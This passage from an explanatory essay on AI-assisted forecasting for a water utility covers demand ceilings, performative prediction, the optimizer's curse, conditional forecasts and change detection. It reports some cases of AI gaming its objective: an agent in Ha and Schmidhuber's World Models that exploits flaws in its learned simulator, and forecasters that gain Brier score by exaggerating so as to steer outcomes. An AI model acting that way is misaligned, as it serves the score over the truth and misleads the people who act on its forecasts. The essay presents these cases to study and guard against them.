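| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
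| Americans who named computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters expected fast AI progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They still underestimated AI revenue by almost half, because many extrapolated annual growth of two or three times, but revenue grew nearly fivefold. But they overestimated public concern about AI and progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some even forecast RE-Bench scores above the maximum possible score of about 1.82.

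Other forecasts of AI have been too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%, although revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This shows that a trend in one measure can be a poor guide to another. It doesn't show that the benchmark trend no longer holds, because work inside a company is messier than a benchmark.

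No standard correction would fix all these errors. Halving every growth rate would have improved many of the runaway epidemic forecasts and made most of the AI forecasts worse.

### Extending the utility's demand trend

Suppose a new district uses 2 units of water a year, and its use is growing by 15% a year. If that continued, the district would use about 230 units in 2060, more than twice the average inflow to the utility's reservoirs.

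The utility should start with what drives use in the district, which is the number of homes times the use per home, plus whatever businesses use. Growth could stop when builders run out of land with planning permission, or when households use less because their bills rise. It could continue for longer if the council opened farmland to building. Todd's record supports this approach. In March 2025, Todd named four sources of AI progress and expected all of them to continue through 2028. So far they have, although several of Todd's numbers were far too low.

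The utility can then compare several ceilings. Each S-curve below starts at 2 units and is now growing by 15% a year:

| Ceiling | What would set it | Use in five years | Use in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | Land that already has permission | 3.7 | 8 |
| 20 units | The council opens up nearby farmland | 3.9 | 19 |
| 40 units | Industry moves in as well | 4.0 | 35 |
| None | | 4.0 | About 230 |

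The ceiling hardly affects a five-year plan, but it affects the 2060 forecast more than any other factor. With a ceiling of 8 units, if current growth were 12% instead of 15%, the 2060 figure would change by only about 0.1 units. The utility's time is therefore better spent studying the council's land policy than refining its estimate of the growth rate.

When the utility consults the adviser, it should explain what the numbers measure, include the full history, and ask for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles under each ceiling. In a simulated city, Lee and colleagues found that leaving the history out of the report raised the average error by about three-quarters. The utility should also leave sample figures out of its instructions, because they found that GPT-5 Mini repeated a sample answer, 0.65, on a quarter of the questions it received one at a time.

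A planner should also ask the adviser for the chance of exceeding particular amounts, because the answers may conflict with its percentiles. If the adviser puts the 90th percentile at 20 units, it should give a 10% chance of use above 20. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the models set upper percentiles too low for growing quantities but overestimated the chance of rare events in the simulated city. For events with an average probability of 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%.

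The utility can't score its 2060 forecast yet, but it can score forecasts for the next few years in many districts. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about two out of 20 outcomes should exceed their forecast's 90th percentile. Six or more would do so only about 1% of the time if the districts are independent. A regional building boom could raise use in many districts at once, so the utility should include districts from different regions. It should calculate the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as a share of each district's current use, so that large districts don't dominate, and check the median as well as the average in case one extreme forecast distorts the average.

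The scores should cover every district, because scoring only the extreme outcomes would favour forecasters who exaggerate. If too many districts grow past their 90th-percentile forecasts, the utility should raise the upper percentiles for the new district and check whether it has set any of the ceilings too low.

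## Allowing for the plan's own effect on the world

The district's demand depends partly on what the council allows, and the council will look at how much water the utility can supply before deciding, so acting on a demand forecast can make the forecast wrong. People respond to the new policy and may also respond to the forecast itself. Searching for the best plan adds another error, because the search tends to pick a plan whose benefits the model overestimates.

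### When people respond to a new policy

Suppose the utility's records show that a 10% price rise cuts water use by about 2%. Every rise in the record was a drought surcharge that ended after a few months. To pay for the reservoir, the utility now plans to double the price permanently. A simple model of the old relation is:

use = constant × price^(−0.2)

If the response to surcharges also holds for a permanent rise, doubling the price cuts use from 80 units to 70 and raises revenue by 74%. But households that expect the price to stay high may replace old toilets and washing machines, and a factory may drill its own well. If the exponent for a permanent rise is −0.5, use falls to 57 units and revenue rises by only 41%, which might not cover the loan for the dam. The model's estimate is correct for surcharges but may not apply to a permanent rise.

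The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about economic models in general in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists fitted relations between quantities such as income and spending, then assumed those relations would stay the same when they used the model to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas pointed out that the relations reflect decisions people made under the policies they expected. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". In one of his examples, people respond differently to a tax change if they expect it to last.

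Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, searched the literature and found virtually no evidence that policy changes had altered fitted relations in the way Lucas described. Lindé (2001) replied in *Testing for the Lucas Critique* by simulating an economy in which policy changes did alter these relations. The standard test often failed to detect the change in samples of realistic length, so the lack of evidence is weak support for ignoring the problem.

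Evidence from water prices is also ambiguous. Olmstead, Hanemann and Stavins (2007), in *Water Demand under Alternative Price Structures*, found that North American households responded more to price where the rate rose with use than where it was flat. They warned that other differences between the cities might explain this.

A utility can reasonably use the old relation to forecast the effect of another short surcharge, but not of a permanent doubling of the price. For a permanent doubling, it would learn more from places that made a similar change, or from a trial in randomly chosen districts. Households in the trial would have to believe that the new price would last, or the trial would only measure their response to a temporary surcharge.

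### When the forecast changes the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank forecasts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts often make themselves less accurate, because drivers switch to the route forecast to be clear.

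Suppose the utility lays pipes to match its demand forecast for a district, and builders put homes where there are pipes. Demand is then:

demand = 10 + e × forecast

The number e measures how strongly the forecast affects demand. If e is negative, a high forecast reduces demand, perhaps because it persuades households to save water. Each year the utility retrains its model, which here means using last year's demand as the new forecast:

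| Year | Forecast if e = 0.5 | Forecast if e = −0.5 | Forecast if e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 53.7 |
| Settles at | 20 | 6.7 | Never |

A forecast that matches the demand it causes must satisfy f = 10 + e × f, so f = 10/(1 − e). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from that value by e. The distance shrinks if e is between −1 and 1, and grows if e is 1.2. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions on its shape. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge.

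An analyst who saw only the demand figures for e = 0.5 would probably think the district was growing, but more slowly over time. Those figures don't show that the utility's own forecasts caused the growth.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that if training includes a suitable penalty on large parameters, retraining can settle on the direction of the stable part of the signal, however strong the model's influence. The size of the forecast can still be wrong. In the example with e = 1.2, if the penalty reduces each new forecast to two-thirds of last year's demand, the forecast settles at 33 while demand settles at 50.

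A published forecast can come true even if it affects the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes how the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. But in 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if the outcome lies between 0 and 100 and changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

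If the response to a forecast is abrupt rather than smooth, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose the council restricts building whenever the utility publishes a shortage probability of 50% or more. The chance of a shortage is 10% with the restriction and 90% without it, so no published probability can be correct. The utility can avoid the problem by publishing both figures and saying which decision each one assumes.

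### A correct forecast can lead to a bad result

At e = 0.5 the forecast of 20 units is exactly right, but half of that demand exists only because the utility forecast it. The forecast's accuracy does not show whether the district is better off with 20 units of demand.

More than one forecast may also be self-consistent. If the utility forecasts 12 units, it might lay no new pipes, nobody would build, and demand would be 12. If it forecasts 20, it might lay the pipes, people would build homes, and demand would be 20. Either forecast would turn out to be accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data a model produces never contradict it.

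Rewarding accuracy can encourage a forecaster to change the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 72.2% matches the chance it produces and has an expected Brier score of 0.2006 (lower is better). A forecast of 75% raises the true chance to only 72.5%, but it scores slightly better, at 0.2000. Exaggerating makes the coin more predictable, which improves the score by more than the miscalibration worsens it.

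Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as distinct from learning to predict the world as it is. The difference is tiny here but would be larger with a stronger response. The utility should therefore be cautious about using the Brier score to reward an adviser for forecasts that its managers act on. If an adviser's warning prompts a repair that prevents the leak, the adviser would score badly even though the warning was useful.

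### When many people use similar forecasters

The value of e also depends on how many people act on the same forecast. Suppose farmers use forecasts of water demand to choose their crops, and e would be −1.5 if they all used the same AI forecaster. If only a fifth of them use it and the rest ignore forecasts, e is about −0.3 and the retrained forecasts soon settle. If four-fifths use it, e is −1.2 and each year's overreaction is 20% larger than the last.

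Using different forecasters helps only if they make different mistakes. If each forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 100 forecasts with independent errors reduces that to 0.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging reduces it only to about 0.7.

Language models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These were not forecasting questions, and leading models can disagree widely about the distant future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models' estimates of the chance of an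 AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

It is less clear how much shared AI forecasts already affect real outcomes. Xu and colleagues list methods for handling feedback between forecasts and outcomes as a task for future research. For now, the utility can at least ask neighbouring suppliers and large water users which forecasts they rely on. If they all plan to buy water from the same river because the same model forecasts a surplus there, their combined purchases may use it up.

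### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

An AI adviser can compare thousands of reservoir designs, but a long search tends to pick one that the model overrates. Suppose ten designs are equally good, and the estimate of each one's value is right on average but has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The design with the highest estimate will on average look about 1.5 better than it is, because choosing the highest estimate favours designs whose errors happen to be positive. With a standard deviation of 3, it will look about 4.6 better. Smith and Winkler named this effect in their 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*.

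Comparing more designs makes the overestimate larger. If the designs are equally good and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer among 100 is overestimated by about 2.5, and the top scorer among 1,000 by about 3.2. An error that affects every design equally, such as an overly high rainfall forecast, doesn't change the ranking, but it still makes all of them look better than they are.

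The search also favours the designs whose quality the model predicts least accurately. If ten designs are equally good, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1 for nine of them and 3 for an unfamiliar one, the search picks the unfamiliar design about 31% of the time, instead of the 10% expected if all ten had the same standard deviation. When it is picked, its predicted quality is too high by about 3.3 on average.

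Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the utility would have expected before the analysis. If v is the variance of the designs' true values around that expectation and s is the standard deviation of the estimate's error, then, for bell-shaped distributions:

revised estimate = expectation + v/(v + s²) × (estimate − expectation)

Suppose v is 1. A familiar design with s = 1 that looks 3 better than expected keeps half of that advantage, or 1.5. An unfamiliar design with s = 3 that looks 5 better keeps a tenth, or 0.5, so it drops to second place. If the utility cannot estimate v and s, it can ask engineers to re-estimate the winning design with data and a model that were not used in the search.

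### Planning inside a learned model

Software agents that plan with a learned model have the same problem. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters. They trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing properly. It scored 2,086 in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, which was no better than moving at random.

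Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by adding randomness to the imitation, which made its quirks harder to exploit. At the best level of randomness, the agent scored 918 in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. With more randomness, the real score fell to 753 because the imitation had become too hard to learn from.

A more direct method is to penalise actions that are unfamiliar to the model. In *MOPO* (2020), Yu, Thomas and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of recorded actions, using:

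score for planning = predicted reward − λ × estimated model error

A larger λ keeps the agent closer to actions for which the model has good data. The penalty generally improved results in tests on simulated robots.

The penalty can make the agent reject a better action. Suppose a familiar rule for releasing water from the reservoir has a predicted value of 5 with an estimated error of 1, and a new rule has a predicted value of 8 with an estimated error of 3. With λ = 1, the new rule scores 5 and the familiar rule scores 4, so the agent chooses the new rule. With λ = 2, the scores are 2 and 3, so it chooses the familiar one. If both predictions are correct, the stricter penalty loses 3 units of value.

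The penalty also depends on a good estimate of the model's error. Researchers often train several copies of a model and use their disagreement as the estimate, but copies trained on the same records may all be wrong in the same way. For example, the weather networks trained without strong cyclones consistently underestimated them. The utility should therefore test an unfamiliar release rule in a physics-based simulation, and if possible on a small reservoir, before relying on it.

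### What follows if X happens, and if we do X

A conditional forecast, written P(Y | X), gives the probability of an outcome Y in cases where X happens. A causal forecast, written P(Y | do(X)), gives the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. Planning requires causal forecasts, but past data directly provide only conditional ones.

Suppose the adviser looks at 100 towns, half of them growing fast, and counts those where water demand later rose sharply:

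| | Built a reservoir | Did not build |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing towns | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Slow-growing towns | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All towns | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Demand rose in 68% of the towns that built a reservoir and 32% of those that did not, so both conditional forecasts are correct. But building made no difference to demand among either fast-growing or slow-growing towns. Fast growth is a confounder because it led towns to build and also raised demand. If it is the only confounder, the causal forecast for a town picked at random is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%, or 50%, with or without a reservoir.

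Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. The economy may then stay bad, so a forecast that it will be weak if the party wins can be correct even if voting for the party does no harm.

The same caution applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's automated risk forecasts. The AI models' forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when it was conditioned on faster progress in AI capabilities over the next six months. A government can't infer from this how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk, because faster progress may come with other changes, such as more investment.

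Alexander suggests combining many conditional forecasts, one for each set of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but not for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works. The method fails if the list of conditions omits an important one, and the list must also leave out anything the plan itself would change. If the utility compares only towns with the same number of new homes, it will miss any demand that a reservoir creates by encouraging people to build.

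The utility will see demand either with the reservoir or without it, so an adviser's forecast for the other case could be badly wrong without lowering the adviser's score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) therefore defines a correct conditional forecast as one that is correct for the case that doesn't happen as well as the one that does.

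### How well AI forecasts the effects of actions

About a year before Alexander's November 2026 essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The AI forecasters seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they expected it to improve gradually.

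The institute now uses Freeciv, the strategy game in which Merrill and colleagues tested growth forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, so they see both versions of the future. In a June 2026 pilot, Lee and colleagues switched a civilization's government to a republic in one test and gave it 500 gold in another. Telling the models about the change moved all nine models' forecasts closer to what then happened. But in a separate check on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360 when the question was about the republic, and hardly changed when the question contained an "if" with no real content. The model was responding to the content of the change, though not necessarily well. The researchers call these tests demonstrations.

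In their larger study in November, Lee and colleagues tested conditional forecasts instead. They gave 24 models one true fact about a game's future and asked them to revise their forecasts. Where the fact mattered, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they often changed them by the wrong amount, so on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals. No model did better than a forecast based on the average frequency of the same event in other games.

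Most of the error came from the models' ordinary forecasts rather than from how they revised them after learning a new fact. Their average squared error against the true probabilities was 0.119. A forecaster who knew the right probability before the fact came out, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015.

To test causal questions, the November study added a vaccine to its simulated epidemic. The models forecast how many new infections there would be if 25%, 50% or 90% of people received it on day 21. All 23 models compared beat a baseline that did not account for the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better (a rank correlation of +0.67). This is encouraging, but the reports described how the disease spread and how well the vaccine worked, while the utility has no such description of its council.

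Real experiments provide stronger evidence. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all randomized trials, and asked them to predict the results. On 862 questions from papers released after its training cutoff, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. For five of the six models tested, the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 75–83% of them.

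Vivalt notes that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast. They are usually small compared with a reservoir, so they rarely change the society around them. A line fitted to Astra's forecasts and the results had a slope of 0.86, a slight sign of the optimizer's curse. A planner who picked the programmes with the largest forecast effects should therefore expect somewhat smaller effects than forecast.

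A model that imitates people well may still be wrong about how they will respond to a change. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested language models that simulated people's answers in social science experiments. When the researchers chose instructions that brought the simulated answers closer to those of people who had received no treatment, the estimates of the treatment's effect got worse.

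The closest test to the utility's problem is by Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *WhatIf-Bench*, who used simulators of water networks, power grids, road traffic and data centres. Each task showed a model how a system had responded to past changes and asked what a further change would do. Skill here means the reduction in error compared with repeating the last observed value:

| | Repeat of a past change | Change beyond the past range |
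|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 43% |
| XGBoost, a standard statistical method | 65% | 7% |
| Linear regression | 49% | −7% |

Claude's skill on changes beyond the past range was 75% when one input changed and 19% when five changed together. Its skill rose from 24% to 58% as the number of past changes in the record grew from one to 64. A plan that combines a new reservoir, a new tariff and new limits on farmers would be among the harder cases, because it makes several changes at once and has few past examples. The tests kept each relation fixed, so they leave out the change in behaviour that Lucas described.

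### Forecasting demand with the reservoir

The utility can use the feedback formula to choose a size for the reservoir. Suppose it forecasts a shortage of 20 units in 2045 if it builds nothing, and expects each unit of new supply to create 0.3 units of new demand through extra housing and crops. If it builds 20 units, demand rises by 6 and it is still 6 units short. To close the gap it needs a supply C that satisfies:

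C = 20 + 0.3 × C

That gives 28.6 units. The answer would be 40 if each unit of supply created 0.5 units of demand, and 20 if it created none. How demand responds to supply may therefore matter more than a small improvement in the inflow forecast. To estimate that response, the adviser should look for towns where something unrelated to growth decided whether a reservoir was built, such as the geology of the site or a lost court case.

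The utility can also change the response. The council could permit new homes only if they have water-saving fittings, or the utility could charge more for summer irrigation. If such measures cut the response from 0.3 to 0.1, the reservoir would need to supply only 22.2 units. The adviser should forecast each version of the plan separately and state its tariff and planning rules. An engineer who did not take part in the search should then check the version that looks best.

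## Noticing change and updating forecasts

The engineer can test the winning plan only against conditions as the utility understands them that year. Suppose average inflow drops from 100 units to 85 soon afterwards, without the utility knowing. The utility gets one inflow figure a year, which varies around the true average with a standard deviation of 10. From these figures it has to judge whether the low years reflect a real change or just chance, how much of the old record to keep, and how wide a range to put around the next forecast.

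### Watching the errors

One check compares each forecast error with the spread of past errors. An inflow below 70 is at least three standard deviations under a forecast of 100 and would occur by chance about once in 740 years, so an alarm set at 70 would rarely go off by mistake. But it would be slow to detect the drop to 85, because a year below 70 would still come only about once in 15 years, and years in the low 80s would not trigger it, however many there were.

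A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, collects these smaller deviations. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. To watch for a drop, the utility calculates each year:

new sum = old sum + (forecast − inflow) − allowance, or 0 if the result is negative

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up each year's shortfall from the expected inflow, minus a fixed allowance, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. The allowance keeps ordinary variation from building up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting it to half the shift one wants to detect, which gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. For a drop of 15 units from an expected inflow of 100, the allowance is 7.5. If the next five inflows are 88, 81, 90, 84 and 83, the sum rises to 4.5, 16, 18.5, 27 and 36.5. With a threshold of 30, the alarm comes in the fifth year, although no single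 year was unusual.

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms and more false ones (the figures are approximate):

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm by 2060 | Average delay after a drop to 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 100 years | 30% | 3.3 years |
| 30 units | 450 years | 7% | 4.7 years |
| 40 units | 2,000 years | 2% | 6.0 years |

The times vary a lot around these averages. For one common design, the software vendor SigmaXL calculates an average of 370 observations before a false alarm but a median of 255. A threshold of 20 is sensible if an alarm only starts a study by the utility's hydrologists, but the utility should wait for stronger evidence if an alarm would trigger water restrictions.

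Smaller shifts are much harder to detect. With a threshold of 30, an alarm for a drop from 100 to 95 would take about 40 years. Even a CUSUM designed to detect a 5-unit drop, with the same false-alarm rate, would take about 25 years. The utility could therefore receive 5% less water for most of the period to 2060 without being able to show it from annual inflows.

Changes are easier to detect with a more accurate model, because smaller errors obscure them less. The snowpack model's errors have a standard deviation of 6. If farmers upstream start taking 15 units, a CUSUM of those errors can detect it in about two years instead of nearly five, again with the same rate of false alarms. Detection also depends on which pattern the utility looks for. If warmer springs halve the effect of snow, the average squared error rises only from 36 to 52, and the utility would need more than 80 years of data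 to have a good chance of noticing that rise. Plotting the errors against the snowpack would reveal the same change in about 14 years.

In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, a review of economic forecasting, Rossi (2019) advises against testing directly whether the model's parameters have changed, because a change in parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy. For example, the forecasts barely lose accuracy if the effect of snow halves during a run of average winters, but they get worse if rainfall becomes more erratic, even though the effect of snow is the same.

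Rossi also recommends measuring accuracy over short stretches. Forecasts of US inflation by the Federal Reserve and by professional forecasters were too low in the 1970s and then too high for two decades. Those errors would partly cancel in an average over the whole period. A model that succeeds during a crisis also may not suit calmer times. The review cites research showing that the indicators that would have helped in the 2007–2009 recession differed from those that helped in normal years.

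### What a check on the inputs misses

Developers can measure a forecast's error only after the outcome is known, so they often monitor the inputs as well, using software that raises an alarm when a new case looks unlike the past data. The utility's check on each new snow survey is one example. It would raise an alarm during a run of mild winters, even if the model still forecast well from the thinner snow. However sensitive it was, it would not detect a change in how much water the farmers take, because that doesn't affect the snow surveys.

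Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that no forecasting method that gives finite ranges can guarantee that each one is reliable unless the forecaster assumes something about how the world can change. If two possible worlds are identical up to and including this year's inputs, any method must give the same range in both, even if the outcome in the second world lands far outside that range.

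The utility can make some assumptions, such as that inflow will not be negative, but these still allow a very wide range of outcomes. It should keep checking the snow surveys, but an unchanged snowpack is not evidence that the forecasts are safe to rely on.

### How much of the past to keep

Ten years after the drop from 100 to 85, the utility has 70 years of records, and their average is 97.9. That forecast is almost 13 units too high. An average of the last ten years has no such bias, but is less precise because it uses fewer years. If w is the number of years in the average, then:

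expected squared error = 100 + 100/w + (bias)²

The first term is the variation in next year's inflow, which no choice of w can reduce. The results for three possible histories are:

| Years in the average | No change | Drop of 3 ten years ago | Drop of 15 ten years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 | 101 | 108 | 267 |
| Last 20 | 105 | 107 | 161 |
| Last 10 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Last 5 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

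If nothing has changed, averaging the last ten years of inflow instead of all 70 raises the expected squared error by about 9. If inflow has dropped by 15 units, it lowers the error by 157. The ten-year average is therefore the better choice if the chance of such a drop is more than about 5%. But old data can still be useful when the change is small. After a drop of 3 units, the full record still gives a lower expected error than the last ten years, although six-sevenths of it comes from before the change.

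The utility can estimate average inflow from recent years and the variation around the average from the whole record, after removing the shift in the average, unless there are signs that the variation has changed too. Ten years are too few to estimate the variation, since the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about a quarter.

Another option is to keep both explanations and update their probabilities. The hydrologists described earlier gave a one-in-five chance that the average had already dropped to 90. If the next three years average 91, that result is 3.3 times as likely under an average of 90 as under one of 100. The odds of the lower average then rise from 0.25 to about 0.83, which is a probability of 45%, and the chance of a year below 80 rises from 5% to about 8%. This avoids a sudden switch between two forecasts, but it works only if at least one of the explanations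 is close to the truth.

*SynForecast* (2026) tested how different forecasting methods use history, using 300 generated monthly series and copies that were identical except for one sudden shift in level. A method that repeats last year's values was unaffected unless the shift fell within the last season. NHITS, a neural network given only the last 18 months of data, performed well when the shift was older than that and badly when it was more recent. An exponential smoothing method, which fits the whole history, lost only a little accuracy when the shift was at least six months old, and did far better than the other two when it was exactly six months old. How a method weights old data can therefore matter more than how much of it the method uses.

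### Robust devices

In *Seeing into the Future*, the economists Castle and Hendry describe several simple ways to recover from a shift without first explaining it. An intercept correction adjusts the next forecast by a recent error. If the snowpack model was 14 units too high last year, the utility subtracts 14 from this year's forecast. Differencing means forecasting the change from the latest value instead of the level, so a lasting shift causes one large error instead of a long series. Averaging over several recent values makes the forecasts from either method less volatile.

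These corrections have a cost in normal times, because they add last year's random variation to this year's. For the snowpack model, when farmers begin taking 15 units a year, the expected squared errors are:

| | No correction | Correct by last year's error | Correct by the average of the last four errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 36 | 72 | 45 |
| First year of abstraction | 261 | 297 | 270 |
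| Second year | 261 | 72 | 172 |
| Third year | 261 | 72 | 101 |
| Fourth year | 261 | 72 | 59 |
| Fifth year onwards | 261 | 72 | 45 |

None of the methods helps in the first year. Castle and Hendry accept that no known method protects against a shift that comes after the forecast. Correcting by the last error works best in the second and third years, and the four-year average works best from the fourth year on.

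Without such help, models with a built-in long-run average can keep failing for some time. Castle and Hendry plot successive two-year forecasts of US output around the 2008 recession, and forecast after forecast points upward while output falls. For UK output from 2008 to 2012, a robust forecasting method had much smaller errors than a conventional one.

The robust device can forecast well without describing the economy well, and Castle and Hendry warn against using it to choose policy. The utility has the same reason for caution. A corrected snowpack model may forecast next year's inflow well, but it leaves out water abstraction, so it cannot estimate what buying back the farmers' licences would achieve.

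Forecasts of growth rates can also hide a lasting error. If the utility forecasts demand growth of 1% a year and the true rate is 2%, each year's error looks like noise, but after ten years the forecast level is more than 9% too low. Castle and Hendry therefore recommend adding up growth forecasts to check the levels they imply. In their simulations, averaging the forecasts from an economic model, a robust device and a simple model based on the previous value often came close to the best result.

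### Ranges that adjust after a miss

A forecast range can fail even if its width was once exactly right. If yearly values average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the range 100 ± 16.45 contains 90% of them. If the average then drops to 85, the same range contains only about 56%.

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build a range around a new forecast, without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. A utility, for example, could take 19 forecasts for years the model was not trained on and sort their errors by size. The range then extends above and below the new forecast by the 18th smallest error. If the new error is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the ranking, the range has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of containing the actual value.

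That condition is the exchangeability assumption, which requires that reordering the cases would not change their probabilities. It is slightly weaker than assuming that years are independent and have the same distribution, but a location shift breaks it, because errors after the shift tend to be larger. Some versions of the method handle particular kinds of change. If only the inputs have shifted, for example, the utility can give more weight to past winters that resemble the new ones. This works only if the relation between input and outcome stays the same, as Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*.

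Their own method drops that requirement and adjusts the range after every outcome:

next miss rate = current miss rate + step × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it did not, and the miss rate is the rate used to build the range. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, one miss lowers the rate from 10% to 5.5%, so the next range is wider. A hit raises the rate by only half a percentage point. After three misses in a row starting from 10%, the rate is below zero, and the method gives a range with no limits.

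Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive rule on the volatility of share prices and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, ordered by time zone. In both cases, its coverage stayed close to 90% over stretches of several hundred forecasts, while a fixed rule had long periods of poor coverage. They show results for only four of the 12 shares, chosen because the fixed rule clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive rule did well on all 12.

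The method's guarantee needs no assumption about how the world changes. After T forecasts, starting from the 10% target, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most:

(0.9 + step) / (T × step)

For 30 yearly forecasts with a step of 0.05, the bound is 0.95/1.5, or 0.63. The guarantee then allows 73% of forecasts to miss, which makes it almost worthless. Fang gives a tighter limit on the number of misses, here 20%, or six years in 30. But the method can stay within that limit by giving unlimited ranges, which don't help a planner.

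Both limits concern the average over many forecasts. A forecaster could achieve exactly 90% coverage by giving a range that includes every possible outcome nine times out of ten and a range that is sure to miss the tenth time. The utility would need 380 forecasts to bring the two-sided limit down to five percentage points. Daily forecasts of water demand would supply them in just over a year, so the method suits daily operations, but yearly inflow forecasts would take 380 years.

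Stronger guarantees require wider forecast ranges. Fang's own method limits the average probability of a miss rather than the observed share of misses. With a 10% target, any method that guarantees this under every possible change must give unlimited ranges for at least the first nine forecasts, because one near-certain miss among them would put the average above 10%.

Holding the average miss rate too close to its target also does harm when nothing has changed. Over 100 forecasts, a perfect 90% range will miss about 10 times, give or take 3. A method that forces the count closer to 10 has to widen or narrow good ranges. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that a method can avoid this harm, in terms of growth rates, if it tolerates deviations as large as those chance produces. A tighter limit makes individual ranges less reliable.

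A wider range can also have the wrong shape. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three time-series foundation models on traffic speeds in California. These models are large networks trained on many different series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. While roads were switching between free flow and congestion, one model's 90% ranges contained only 55% of outcomes. The adaptive rule raised the models' coverage by 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points.

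This is because traffic at such moments either keeps moving at about 65 mph or slows to about 15, while the models' ranges centred on speeds in between. Mixing in past outcomes from similar moments raised the worst model's coverage from 55% to 71%. If a court is about to rule on the farmers' licences, the utility should likewise use two inflow forecasts, one for each ruling, instead of a single wide range around the middle.

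### Updating language models and time-series models

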